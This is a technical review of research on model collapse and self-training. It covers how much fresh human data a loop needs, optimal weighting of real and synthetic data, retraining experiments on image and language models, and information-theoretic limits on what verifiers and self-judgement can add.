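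Turgeman and Tirer suggest that the simple training recipe or the small model may be to blame. Another possible cause is the kind of consistent error that makes accumulate fail without fresh data. With fresh data, a constant miss of b in every generated batch no longer adds up without limit, but the pool still settles at a distance from the truth of

b · (1 − f)/f

This is a third of b at f = 0.75, three times b at f = 0.25 and 99 times b at f = 0.01, and further rounds at the same share don't reduce it. The diffusion test used one run per setting, so we can't tell from it which explanation is right. But in that test, a network with a constant supply of fresh data improved on its starting point and then stopped improving.

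### Does a vanishing share force collapse?

Zenil (2026), in *On the Limits of Self-Improving in LLMs*, comes to a much bleaker conclusion: as f tends to zero, degeneration is inevitable, whatever the model's architecture. This seems to contradict the proof that f = 1/log t is enough. Zenil describes the model's mean by

μₜ₊₁ = (1 − fₜ) μₜ + fₜ μ + ξₜ

where μ is the true mean and ξₜ is the error that training and finite sampling add in round t. As f shrinks, so does the pull towards μ, and the errors pile up in a random walk.

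The two results differ because they make different assumptions about the size of ξₜ. Zenil gives it the same variance v in every round, which describes a loop that discards its old data and never enlarges its batches. Zenil's conclusion is correct for such a loop. If f shrinks slowly, the expected squared error is about v/(2f), so it grows without limit, as the lower rows of the table above suggest. But in a loop that accumulates data, each batch's sampling error enters the pool with a weight of only about 1/t, and with Bakshi and Chakraborty's growing batches, the error itself also shrinks.

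Zenil also considers an idealised model that copies its training mixture exactly. With no noise, each round multiplies the remaining gap to the truth by 1 − fₜ, and the gap closes whenever the fresh shares add up to infinity. This can happen even if the shares shrink toward zero, as with fₜ = 1/√t. The drift occurs because the fresh data's pull toward the truth weakens while the noise does not.

Real training is always somewhat random, however large the dataset, so each model would be slightly off. When data accumulates, though, these errors would not build up, because the random error of one training run affects later rounds only through the batch that model generates, which again has a weight of about 1/t. Zenil's theorem therefore shows a danger of replacing data at constant batch size, but it doesn't prove that a self-training loop must degenerate once its fresh share approaches zero.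 Zenil's paper also exempts systems whose ground truth is encoded in a formal, executable environment, such as a game engine.

### Giving fresh data more weight

A developer who knows which items are fresh can give them extra weight while still training on the rest. He, Xu and Cheng (2025), in *Recursive Learning Without Collapse*, worked out the best weight for a loop that receives n fresh items per round, generates m more, and discards both afterwards. Such a loop is worth studying partly because privacy laws may limit how long a company can store personal data.

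For the mean of a Gaussian with variance σ², the new estimate is w times the average of the fresh items plus 1 − w times the average of the generated ones. If k = n/m, the long-run squared error is

(σ²/n) · (w² + (1 − w)² k) / (2w − w²)

and the weight that minimises it is

w* = (√(k² + 4k) − k) / 2

At this weight, the error is exactly w* times the error from the fresh batch alone. Since w* is always below 1, adding synthetic data with the right weighting always reduces the error in this setting.

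With equal numbers of fresh and generated items, w* is 0.618, the reciprocal of the golden ratio. If the squared error of the fresh average is 1, the generated average has the same sampling error plus the error of the model that produced it, which is 0.618 in the long run, for a total of 1.618. The usual rule for combining two independent estimates is to weight them in inverse proportion to their squared errors, which gives the fresh data a weight of 1.618/2.618, or 0.618.

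The golden ratio here is a training weight, not a recommended share of fresh data. The fresh share in this example is 0.5. Knowing the source of each item matters more when fresh data is scarcer. The next table gives each error as a multiple of the error from an all-real batch of the same total size.

| Fresh share f | Fresh items alone | Everything pooled equally | Best weight on fresh items | Everything at best weight |
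|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.3 | 0.62 | 1.2 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 5.3 | 0.28 | 2.8 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 50 | 0.096 | 9.6 |

As f shrinks, the error grows like 1/(2f) with equal pooling, but only like 1/√f with the best weight. He and colleagues proved that equal pooling is never optimal. They found the same formula for the covariance, for a broad class of regression models and for distributions of unknown shape, in the limit of large samples. The error of the estimated covariance still grows without limit if the weight on fresh data is below about 1/m.

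If the weight and n stay constant, the error eventually stops falling, because each round weakens the influence of fresh items from earlier rounds. He and colleagues showed that the error can keep falling if the developer generates enough items in each round and chooses the weight according to the planned number of rounds, T. The error then falls in proportion to (log T)/T, which is only slightly worse than the 1/T that storing every fresh item would give. This works because a very large generated batch has almost no sampling error, so it preserves nearly all the information in the previous model. The loop still needs new data in every round, but it has little need to store data from earlier rounds.

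Garg, Bhattacharya and Sur (2025), in *Preventing Model Collapse Under Overparametrization*, extended the result to linear regression with more parameters than training examples, which is closer to modern neural networks. Their loop uses the same inputs in every round, with one set of fresh real labels and one set of generated labels. When the model fits its training labels exactly with the smallest possible parameters, the best constant weight on the real labels is again 0.618. If this weight can change between rounds, the best sequence is 1, 2/3, 5/8, 13/21 and so on, which quickly approaches 0.618. With ridge regression, which penalises large parameters, they found in several standard settings that the real labels should get at least half the total weight, and nearly all of it when the penalty is very strong.

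In the exact-fit case, mixing reduces only the part of the error that comes from noisy labels. Another part comes from having too few inputs to determine all the weights, and new labels for the same inputs don't reduce it. With twice as many weights as examples and uncorrelated inputs of equal variance, the model misses half of the signal's strength no matter how many rounds of fresh labels it receives.

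Garg and colleagues also examined two cases with less favourable data. If the loop reuses the original labels instead of getting new ones, the best weight on generated labels is zero. If the inputs change every round and only some of them receive real labels, plain pooling can't prevent collapse for certain ratios of model weights to examples.

### Bad starting points and fixed errors

A steady supply of fresh data may fail to move a model that starts in the wrong place. Bakshi and Chakraborty give an example with only two possible models, Gaussians with variance 1 centred on 0 and 1. The true model is the one at 0, but the loop starts at 1. If a fraction f of each batch is fresh and the batch is very large, the mean of the mixed data is 1 − f. When f is below 1/2, this mean is closer to 1 than to 0, so the wrong model still fits best and the loop never leaves it. If the family included all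 the Gaussians in between, any positive f would start to move the model towards the truth.

In 2024, Quentin Bertrand and others proved a result with similar conditions for more general generative models. Retraining on a mixture of real and generated data is stable if the first model is close enough to the true distribution and the proportion of real data is large enough. He and colleagues describe this loop as pairing one fixed real dataset with the latest generated batch, so f is zero after the first round and the theorem is only about the model not getting worse.

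*Strong Model Collapse* (2024), by Elvis Dohmatob and others, seems to contradict the more hopeful proofs altogether. It finds that even a tiny share of synthetic data can do lasting harm, that the best mixture contains none, and that reweighting the real and synthetic data in a single round of training does not avoid the problem. By contrast, a separate paper by He and colleagues recommends giving synthetic data 38% of the weight when there are equal amounts of real and synthetic data.

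The results conflict mostly because they assume different sources of synthetic data. Garg and colleagues point out that *Strong Model Collapse* combines real data with data from a different distribution, not with data from a fitted model. The error of that distribution is fixed. Suppose its mean is off by one standard deviation and it supplies 1% of the training set. The pooled mean is then off by 0.01 standard deviations, however large the set becomes. Sampling error is larger than this until the set reaches about 10,000 items. After that, adding more data in the same mixture brings hardly any gain, so "collapse" here means a limit on improvement, not necessarily a bad model.

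In the loops that converge, the model generates its own synthetic data. Fresh data improves the model, which then generates better data, so the error doesn't get stuck at a fixed level. But this depends on the model's errors averaging out. A model with a consistent error behaves partly like the fixed source of synthetic data in *Strong Model Collapse*.

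## Retraining experiments on image and language models

Neural networks make both random and consistent errors, and only the random ones average out over many rounds of retraining. Proofs about simple models don't show which kind matters more in a real network, so researchers have trained networks on their own output for several rounds and compared each new network with real data.

### The first demonstrations of collapse

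The best-known of these experiments is in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, which also contains the Gaussian proof. Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-125M, Meta's pre-trained 125-million-parameter language model, on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The fine-tuned model generated an artificial version of the collection to train the next model, and each later model trained on text generated by the one before it. In one version, every round after the first used only generated text. In the other, a random 10% of the original text stayed in the training set. The models became worse at predicting real text in the first version, but only slightly worse in the second. The 10% was old text, so f was 0 in both versions, and the experiment compares discarding all the human data with reusing a little of it.

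Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD*, tested image generators and trained each new network from scratch. Their main model was StyleGAN2, which first trained on 70,000 photographs of faces. In the fully synthetic loop, each later network trained only on 70,000 images from the one before it. The researchers measured the FID, precision (the share of generated images that resemble real ones) and recall (the share of real images that fall within the generator's range). Within five rounds, the FID rose, and precision and recall fell. Faint cross-hatching on the first network's faces also became more visible with each round. The researchers think the network's architecture may cause it. If so, the error is consistent, and larger batches would not remove it.

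Many image generators have a setting that keeps samples close to the model's most typical outputs, which makes the pictures look better but more alike. With this setting on, precision (a measure of image quality) held up, but recall (a measure of variety) fell even faster than without it. In a loop trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the generated digits were illegible by round ten without the setting. The setting kept them legible, but the variety of handwriting disappeared.

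In a second loop, the 70,000 real photographs stayed in the training set and all the generated images accumulated there too. Quality and diversity still declined, but more slowly. Gerstgrasser and colleagues reinterpreted this result as a plateau.

The third loop, which received fresh data, was tested only on a small scale. One test used MNIST, with 2,000 fresh and 2,000 generated images per round (f = 0.5). Another used a 100-dimensional Gaussian, with 100 fresh and 900 generated samples per round (f = 0.1). In both, the error settled at a level that didn't depend on how much real data the first model had received. Bakshi and Chakraborty's formula predicts the same for batches of constant size.

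Alemohammad and colleagues then increased the total amount of data in the Gaussian loop while holding f at 0.1. With unbiased sampling, the error kept falling as the dataset grew. But when they reduced the variance of the generated samples by as little as 3%, the gains from more data shrank until the error nearly stopped falling. A constant share of fresh data may therefore not be enough to keep a model improving if developers generate data with a setting that favours typical outputs.

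### Keeping the old data

Gerstgrasser and colleagues compared replace and accumulate in an experiment on TinyStories. The table gives the loss on unseen stories from the original collection. The loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct next token, so a loss of 1.82 corresponds to a typical probability of about 16%. In the column "Replace, larger batches", the loop discarded its old data but generated enough text to match the size of the accumulated pool.

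| Model | Round 1 | Accumulate, round 4 | Replace, round 4 | Replace, larger batches, round 4 | Replace, round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 9 million parameters | 1.82 | 1.74 | 2.39 | 2.18 | 2.91 |
| Same, low temperature | 1.82 | 1.75 | 5.82 | not run | 9.85 |
| Same, a fifth of the stories | 2.56 | 2.28 | 3.21 | 2.91 | 3.72 |
| Same, a fifth of the stories, three passes | 1.99 | 1.87 | 2.62 | not run | not run |
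| Llama 2, 125 million parameters | 1.71 | 1.59 | 2.23 | not run | not run |

When each round's generated data replaced the earlier training data, the smallest model's typical probability for the correct token fell from 16% to 5% in ten rounds. Larger batches slowed the decline without stopping it, as the regression theory predicts. Sampling at a low temperature, which makes a language model choose its most likely tokens more often, made the decline far worse.

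Under accumulate, every model got better, although f was 0 and nobody checked the stories. This is probably because the first model had not learned all it could from its data. In most runs it trained on the stories only once, whereas the round 4 model trained on four times as much text. The runs on a fifth of the stories support this explanation. Adding three generated batches lowered the loss from 2.56 to 2.28, but training on the original stories three times lowered it to 1.99. Accumulating after three passes lowered it further, to 1.87. However, Gerstgrasser and colleagues did not train a model for equally long on the original stories alone, so it is unclear whether the generated stories helped more than extra passes over the originals would have.

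The same researchers also trained a diffusion model for eight rounds on 40,000 three-dimensional shapes of drug-like molecules. Under replace, the loss jumped in the first synthetic round and then changed little. Under accumulate, it stayed roughly constant. Their third test used a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses images and reconstructs them, on photographs of celebrities. Under replace, the autoencoder ended up generating essentially one face. Under accumulate, the error still rose, but much more slowly. The faces still varied in major features such as gender, but rarer features such as glasses and accessories largely disappeared, even though the loop never discarded a real photograph.

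Kazdan and colleagues repeated the comparison on much larger language models, Google's Gemma 2 with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model for ten rounds on HelpSteer2, a set of instructions and responses. The first round used about 12,500 examples, and each later round either replaced the previous examples with the same number of new ones or added that many to them. At all three sizes, the loss on real examples rose when they replaced the data and stayed bounded when they accumulated it.

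### When compute is limited

Training on all the accumulated data takes more compute every round, so Kazdan and colleagues also tested Dey and Donoho's rule of training on a fixed-size random sample of it. If each round adds as much data as the original set contained, the original data makes up about 10% of the sample in round 10 and 1% in round 100.

They tried this rule on Gaussians, kernel density estimation, linear regression, Gemma 2 fine-tuning and TinyStories pre-training. In all five, the loss was lower than with replace but higher than with accumulate, and it usually levelled off. A developer with a fixed compute budget can therefore avoid runaway decline by keeping an archive and sampling from it, though the error will be higher than with full accumulation. The model generally gets worse before it levels off, so a developer with no fresh data and no way to select good samples would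 usually do better to keep the first model.

Small image models did worse under this rule. Shi, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at Model Collapse*, trained diffusion models with 16 to 19 million parameters on sets of 8,192 to 32,768 small images. In one run, the FID reached 75.7 by round eight. The models also increasingly copied their training images. The runs lasted fewer than ten rounds, which Shi and colleagues consider too few to tell whether the copying would have levelled off.

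Choosing training images that lay far apart from one another, instead of choosing at random, lowered the FID at round eight from 75.7 to 44.7. The generated images had clustered tightly, so this method tended to pick real photographs. In the run on faces, 65% of the images it chose for round eight were real, compared with 12.5% under random sampling. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from restoring the original data's share of the training set.

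Shi and colleagues also ran a single round with fresh data. The first model trained on 32,768 real images and had an FID of 28.0. The researchers pooled those images with 10,000 fresh and 10,000 generated ones (f = 0.5) and trained a second model on 40,000 images drawn at random from the pool. Its FID was slightly worse, at 30.8. A random draw of that size contains about 32,400 real images, nearly as many as before, plus 7,600 generated ones. Because the training set was capped, the fresh images mostly replaced older real ones, while the generated images made the set larger. Choosing images that lay far apart, instead of at random, gave an FID of 27.5, barely better than the first model. The paper doesn't report the most useful comparison, a model trained on all 42,768 real images.

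### Larger language models trained on their own text

In *Demystifying Mixed Outcomes of Self-Training*, Nakamura, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026) addressed two possible objections to such results, that they come from tiny models and that they measure resemblance to old data instead of usefulness. They used the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of OLMo-2, a family of openly published language models. In each of three rounds, the model generated a billion tokens and then continued its pre-training on them. This is a form of the replace rule, but each round starts from the previous model's weights, so the model still has what it learned from human text.

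The model generated each passage either without a prompt or from a prompt of 3 or 64 tokens of its original pre-training text. The table gives the model's average score on six standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, and its perplexity on the original corpus. Perplexity measures how badly the model predicts text, and a perplexity of 11 is about equivalent to choosing among 11 equally likely tokens.

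| Model and prompt | Score at start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Perplexity, start to round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion, no prompt | 59.9 | 59.5 | 58.9 | 58.6 | 11.0 to 11.8 |
| 7 billion, 3 tokens | 59.9 | 59.2 | 58.7 | 58.4 | 11.0 to 12.0 |
| 7 billion, 64 tokens | 59.9 | 59.8 | 59.5 | 59.0 | 11.0 to 12.0 |
| 13 billion, no prompt | 65.3 | 64.5 | 64.2 | 63.6 | 9.6 to 10.2 |
| 13 billion, 3 tokens | 65.3 | 64.6 | 64.0 | 63.1 | 9.6 to 10.1 |
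| 13 billion, 64 tokens | 65.3 | 64.0 | 63.9 | 63.6 | 9.6 to 10.1 |

The average score fell in every round of every run, for a total loss of one or two points in three rounds. Nakamura and colleagues call this model collapse, but it is a mild case.

For one round of the smaller model, they also generated three times as much text and kept only the third with the lowest, middle or highest perplexity. The average scores were 59.8, 59.9 and 59.5 respectively, so the best filter preserved the starting score but didn't raise it. All three filters rely on the model's own probabilities, so they give the model no outside information about which passages are true or well written.

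As a control, the researchers trained the same models on a billion tokens from the corpus that OLMo-2's developers used for the next stage of pre-training. The smaller model's average rose from 59.9 to 60.6, but the larger model's stayed at 65.3. The control suggests that the training settings did not cause the decline. A billion tokens may be too few to improve the larger model's average, even when the text is new to it.

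The researchers also looked for the cause of the decline. The variety of the generated text had no consistent relationship with the scores, and quality seemed more important. When GPT-4o compared generated passages with passages from the original corpus, it usually chose the originals, and it did so more often with each round. For the smaller model without prompts, it chose the original in 86% of comparisons in round 1 and 98% in round 3.

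Nakamura and colleagues conclude that the gains reported in other studies of self-improvement probably come from human-designed pipelines that inject "external intelligence", not from the model refining itself. Their experiment shows that a simple pipeline failed, but it doesn't test this explanation because it has no run with a carefully designed one.

The phrase "human-designed" also covers several kinds of help. People may write the training procedure once, supply new text in every round, or provide a program that checks answers. If a training procedure counts as external intelligence, the conclusion is true of every self-training loop, since people design all of them, but it doesn't help estimate how much new data a loop needs. *Absolute Zero* uses a human-designed procedure and an outside executor but no fresh data. To test the claim properly, researchers would have to keep the procedure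 the same and remove the outside text and the outside verdicts one at a time. The OLMo-2 results support only the narrower claim that models of this size don't improve simply by continuing to train on their own unchecked text.

### Generated questions with answers from a stronger model

*Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a training loop that does improve the model. The method, KITE, starts with a set of human-written questions and answers. In each round, it uses the model's mistakes to estimate which skills are weak, and the model writes 2,000 questions that target those skills. The model then answers each question ten times. KITE discards questions on which the answers nearly all agree or differ wildly, and keeps 500 of the rest. A stronger outside model, OpenAI's gpt-5-mini, verifies and standardises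 the answers. The researchers then add the new questions and answers to the existing set and fine-tune the original model again on all of it.

The table shows average scores on four maths and science tests after five rounds. Self-Instruct is an older method in which a model writes new tasks after seeing a few examples. In this comparison, gpt-5-mini also labelled the Self-Instruct data.

| Model | Start | Human data only | Self-Instruct | KITE |
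|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3, 4 billion | 71.1 | 71.9 | 71.5 | 72.9 |
| Qwen 3, 1.7 billion | 59.5 | 60.7 | 60.0 | 61.5 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 46.3 | 47.5 | 46.7 | 48.4 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 43.5 | 44.6 | 43.9 | 45.2 |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 57.2 | 58.5 | 57.6 | 59.2 |

In four of the five cases, the human data alone produced more than half of KITE's gain over the starting model. The synthetic questions added between 0.7 and 1.0 points. With Self-Instruct's questions, every model scored lower than it did with human data alone. In a longer run with the 3-billion-parameter Llama model, scores rose in all nine rounds, but by less and less, so they seemed to be approaching a plateau.

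The questions are synthetic, and f is 0 after the human data enters, but a stronger outside model labels the loop's answers in every round. Luo and colleagues argue that these labels don't explain KITE's advantage, since Self-Instruct used the same labeller and did worse. That comparison shows that the choice of questions matters, but not that the loop would work without the labeller. KITE looks for questions on which the model is uncertain between plausible answers, and a stronger model's answers may be most useful on those questions. KITE's advantage could therefore come from choosing better questions for the labeller.

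Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their loop involves some distillation and is not pure self-improvement. They could measure how much by having the trained model label its own questions, for instance by majority vote, but they don't report such a run on the four tests. In a separate experiment on Wikipedia text, KITE's data kept perplexity stable over five models without clearly improving it, while ordinary high-temperature samples made it rise steadily.

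### How much synthetic text to mix in

Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, measured the best mixture of human and synthetic text at a larger scale. They trained over 1,000 language models of up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens of text. The human text came from Common Crawl, an archive of web pages. Most of the synthetic text came from Mistral-7B, a separate model, which rephrased web pages or wrote textbook chapters on topics from the web.

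When the data budget was large, a mixture of one third rewritten text and two thirds original web text reached a given loss five to ten times faster than web text alone. Rewritten text alone was no better than web text, and textbook chapters alone were clearly worse. In a finer search, the best share of text rewritten in an encyclopedic style was about 30% at every scale. For text rewritten as questions and answers, the best share fell from about 50% in the smaller training runs to about 30% in the larger ones. The best share of textbook chapters was often below 5% in the smaller runs. These figures are approximate because the search tested no shares between 20% and 50%, although an earlier set of runs had tested 33%.

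The 30% figure is close to He and colleagues' 38% weight for synthetic data, but that weight is for a model that trains repeatedly on its own samples. Kang and colleagues trained each model once, on text from a different model, and they say they did not investigate the effects of repeated rounds.

The rewritten pages are also based on human documents, which may explain why they worked better than the textbook chapters. Since the web text was unfiltered, some of the gain may have come from cleaning up messy pages. A developer who already filters web text carefully might gain less from rewriting it.

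A stronger model didn't always produce better training data. Text from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model was more useful than text from a 3-billion-parameter one, but text from a 70-billion-parameter version was no better than the 8-billion model's. In the encyclopedic style, it was worse.

The best proportion of synthetic data also depends on how much real data is available. Kazdan and colleagues fine-tuned the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 on many combinations of real HelpSteer2 examples and synthetic ones. With 1,024 real examples or fewer, adding some synthetic data lowered the loss, and about 1,000 synthetic examples worked best. With more real examples, adding synthetic data almost always did harm. The number of real examples explained 59% of the variation in the loss, and their share of the mixture explained 34%.

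This experiment also ran for a single round, and the model that generated the synthetic examples had been trained on HelpSteer2. A new model given only 128 real examples could therefore learn indirectly from many others through the synthetic ones. A loop with only 128 real examples in total would not have that advantage.

### Correctness, scale and fresh data

Of these loops, only Luo and colleagues' checked whether its answers were correct, and it relied on a stronger model to do so. The others selected for typical images, text with a certain perplexity, or pictures that differed from one another, all criteria that false content can meet. Kazdan and colleagues call their experiments pessimistic because the experiments ignore data quality, whereas developers filter their data heavily.

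The experiments were also much smaller than commercial training runs. The language models that researchers retrained from scratch in a loop had at most 125 million parameters. Loops with larger models added either 500 to about 12,500 examples or a billion tokens per round, while commercial models train on trillions of tokens. Larger batches would reduce the random errors but not the consistent ones, so commercial training could go better or worse than these experiments suggest.

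There is even less evidence on how much fresh data a loop needs. The experiments that added fresh data in every round trained models on handwritten digits, Gaussians or, in Turgeman and Tirer's test, the small photographs of CIFAR-10. None of the language-model experiments varied f over several rounds, so they can't be used to estimate how much new text would turn a decline into a lasting gain.

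## Theory of what a verifier adds

A closed loop that fits a Gaussian learns nothing new after its first round, and the same argument seems to apply to language models. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, treat this as a puzzle, because language models do seem to improve by training on answers they have selected themselves. The argument has three premises:

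- A model's outputs depend only on its weights and on random numbers that have nothing to do with the world.
- The next model's weights depend only on those outputs, the old weights and more random numbers.
- Processing data cannot increase the information it contains about something else.

The last premise is a theorem, the data processing inequality. Mutual information, I(A; B), measures how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. If W stands for the facts about the world, X for data about them and Y for anything computed from X, then

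I(Y; W) ≤ I(X; W)

If X is one model's weights and Y is the next model's, it follows that no later model contains more information about the world than the first.

The argument's second premise is false if a verifier draws on something outside the loop, because the next model then also depends on the verifier's verdicts. Even if all the premises hold, a model may become more capable without gaining information in this sense, because it may have been unable to use all the information it already had.

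### The information in a verdict

Suppose a model attempts a problem many times and a fraction Z of the attempts pass a check. Keeping only the passes gives a new distribution q, which assigns probability 0 to every failed answer and divides the original probability p of every passing answer by Z:

q(y) = p(y) / Z if y passes, and 0 otherwise

The usual measure of how far q has moved from p is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log₂(q/p) over answers drawn from q. Since log₂(q/p) equals log₂(1/Z) for every passing answer, the divergence is exactly log₂(1/Z) bits, as *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (2024) derives. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) proves that every other distribution made up entirely of passing answers is farther from p.

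At a pass rate of 1 in 1,000, the shift is about 10 bits. That may seem too much for a pass-or-fail verdict, which can convey at most one bit. In fact each verdict conveys far less than one bit, because the model nearly always fails and the verdict is seldom a surprise. The essay *bits per sample* notes that a verdict can teach no more than the prior uncertainty about it, which is

Z log₂(1/Z) + (1 − Z) log₂(1/(1 − Z))

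or about 0.011 bits at this pass rate. The two figures are compatible because the model needs 1,000 attempts, on average, for each pass. Those attempts yield about 11.4 bits in total, 10 from the pass and 1.4 from the 999 failures.

| Pass rate Z | Shift from keeping only passes | Information per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1.0 bits | 1.0 bits |
| 1 in 10 | 3.3 bits | 0.47 bits |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10.0 bits | 0.011 bits |
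| 1 in 1,000,000 | 19.9 bits | 0.00002 bits |

A smaller shift is enough if the model only has to succeed some of the time. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) derives the least distance a model must move to raise its success rate from α to η:

η log₂(η/α) + (1 − η) log₂((1 − η)/(1 − α))

Going from 1 in 1,000 to one half takes at least 4.0 bits, and reaching 90% takes at least 8.5.

Text supplies information much faster. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, Toby Ord estimates that a model gains about 3 bits per token for most of pre-training. At that rate, four tokens of text contain as much information as a thousand verdicts at a pass rate of 1 in 1,000. Yet reinforcement learning works very well in practice, and *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) tries to explain why. Part of the reason may be that some bits are more useful than others.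 Many of the bits in a web page concern the writer's choice of words, while ten bits about which solution is correct can identify it among a thousand.

Some verifiers return more than a right-or-wrong verdict. In Schröder's *The Frontier Must Grow* (2026), an interpreter supplies a program's true output, so the model can learn even from problems it never solves. If the model gave the correct answer a probability of 1 in 1,000, seeing that answer provides about 10 bits every time, whereas a verdict alone would provide them only when the model guessed correctly, about once in a thousand attempts.

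The formula log₂(1/Z) measures how far a filter moves the model, but not whether it moves the model toward correct answers. A filter that kept only answers ending in some rare phrase could also cause a 10-bit shift. *Odds Law* (2026) proves that a verdict cannot contain more information about correctness than the evidence available to the verifier. If a checker accepts 90% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones, and 1 answer in 1,000 is correct, then only about 1 in 112 accepted answers is correct. A second check of the same quality, with independent errors, would raise that to about 1 in 13, while repeating the first check on the same evidence would add nothing.

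### When nothing passes

If Z is zero, there is no distribution of passing answers to train on, and Dymetman's analysis explicitly excludes this case. A tiny Z has almost the same effect in practice. At a pass rate of one in a million, a thousand attempts have a 99.9% chance of producing no pass, and a thousand failures provide about 0.001 bits. Reinforcement learning also stalls, because all the attempts earn the same reward and there is no basis for favoring one over another.

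Filtering also preserves the relative probabilities of the passing answers, so it can't introduce an answer the model never writes. But this limit applies to one problem at a time. A network that trains on its successes at easier problems may learn something that raises its pass rate on harder ones from zero to a usable level. A self-training loop therefore needs a supply of problems that the model sometimes solves, and the reward in *Absolute Zero* encourages the proposer to write such problems.

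Pass-or-fail rewards can also reduce the variety of a model's answers, which leaves later rounds with less to select from. Dymetman gives an example with five possible answers, three of them correct. The original model gives the correct ones with probabilities of 10%, 22% and 18%. Keeping only correct answers doubles these probabilities and moves the model 1 bit from the original. A model that always gave the first answer would earn the same reward, but it would be 3.3 bits from the original and would never give the other two correct answers.

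Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the original model, and in theory a very weak penalty selects the varied solution. But a real network may be unable to match that solution exactly, and a weak penalty can then favour a narrow model that is right slightly more often. In Dymetman's example, the weak penalty favours a model that is right 98% of the time but gives the same answer 88% of the time over one that is right 93% of the time and keeps most of the original variety.

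### Working out what is already implied

The second way to resist the objection doesn't require any outside information. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of AlphaZero, which learned chess from the rules and its own games. The rules are short, and anyone with unlimited computing time could derive the best move in every position from them. By Shannon's measure, AlphaZero's training therefore added almost no information, although it produced megabytes of strategic knowledge and superhuman play.

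The data processing inequality still holds here, but it limits how much information is present, not how much of it a learner can use. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) illustrates the difference with a learner that inspects a record one position at a time. The learner starts with no information and gains all log₂ n bits once it can inspect all n positions, although the record never changes.

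Finzi and colleagues propose a measure of what a learner with limited computation can extract from data. Among all the programs that can model the data X within a time limit T, they find the program P that minimises

(length of P) + (average of log₂ 1/P(X))

The length of this program is the *epiplexity* of the data, the amount of structure the learner can absorb. The second term is the time-bounded entropy, the part that still looks random to the learner. A rough way to estimate epiplexity is to train a network on the data and take the area between its loss curve and its final loss. The area is small if the network learns everything at once or learns nothing, and large if the loss keeps falling for a long time.

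They tested this on cellular automata, rows of cells that switch on and off according to a fixed rule about their neighbours. Language models saw a random row of 64 cells and had to predict the row after 48 steps. With rule 15, the models quickly learned to predict perfectly. With rule 30, they made no progress, because the result looked random to them. With rule 54, they kept improving with more compute. All three rules are equally simple and take the same amount of computation to run, but only rule 54 generated much learnable structure.

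Computation can thus give a limited learner something new to learn, but it can also generate endless useless data. Cryptographic random number generators, an extreme case, expand a short seed into a long string that no fast program can distinguish from true randomness. Finzi and colleagues prove that the epiplexity of such strings is nearly constant, however long they are.

Liu and colleagues apply the measure to self-play, with limits on the model's size and the computation it uses for each answer. In their account, proposing, solving and verifying are three ways of processing the same weights, but some are much easier than others. For example, multiplying two primes is easy, but recovering them from the product is hard. A proposer can therefore use little computation to create problems that the solver can learn a lot from, provided they are neither trivial nor so hard that the answers look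 random.

Liu and colleagues argue that a loop can keep improving only if the learnable information in its data grows from round to round. When they ran self-play on the three kinds of programming task from *Absolute Zero*, epiplexity, a measure of that information, instead fluctuated sharply. Tasks that required writing a program from examples contained the most learnable information. The amount extracted rose with solver size up to a point and then fell, which they attribute to memorisation.

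They conclude that a loop needs growing model capacity and outside sources to keep improving. Because a closed loop has a finite stock of information, they want the model to look for documents related to its current failures and build new tasks from them. The stock is finite, but that doesn't determine how soon a loop will exhaust it. The rules of chess are also finite, and AlphaZero became a very strong player by training with them. Their case for outside sources therefore depends mainly on evidence that current loops stall, and their own experiments were small. They also acknowledge that epiplexity is new, few researchers have tested it, and it can count structure that is useless for the task.

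Reasoning can only reveal what a model's knowledge implies. It may yield a new theorem, but not the result of yesterday's election or of an experiment nobody has run. A model also makes mistakes as it reasons, so it needs some way to tell good reasoning from bad.

### A model as its own judge

Without an outside verifier, the model has to judge its own work. This may help, since checking an answer is often easier than finding one. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measure the benefit as the *generation-verification gap*. If J is the average score of a model's answers, then

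gap = J(answers weighted by the model's own judgement) − J(all answers)

If 40% of a model's answers are correct, but 57% of the answers it approves are correct, the gap is 17 percentage points. Training on the approved answers should raise the model's accuracy by about that much, minus whatever the training fails to transfer. The improvement requires answers of varying quality, a judge that can tell good answers from bad ones, and training that reproduces the selected answers faithfully.

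Song and colleagues had models write 128 answers to each question and judge them all. On maths problems, the smallest models had nothing to gain from their own judgement. With a good judging method, models pre-trained with more compute could achieve a steadily larger share of the possible improvement.

On factual questions, the gap was below one percentage point at every size, although the largest model answered 41% of them correctly. A model that doesn't know a fact also can't check an answer that depends on it. On small Sudoku puzzles, which are much easier to check than to solve, only the largest models benefited. A 72-billion-parameter model solved 8.8% of the puzzles, but about 26% of the solutions it approved were correct.

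When Song and colleagues repeatedly trained models with 7 to 72 billion parameters on answers to school maths problems that the models had generated and approved themselves, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds at every size. Part of the smaller models' first-round gain came from learning the required answer format. The models became more likely to produce at least one correct answer in a few attempts but less likely to do so in many attempts, possibly because they rejected answers that were correct but unusual.

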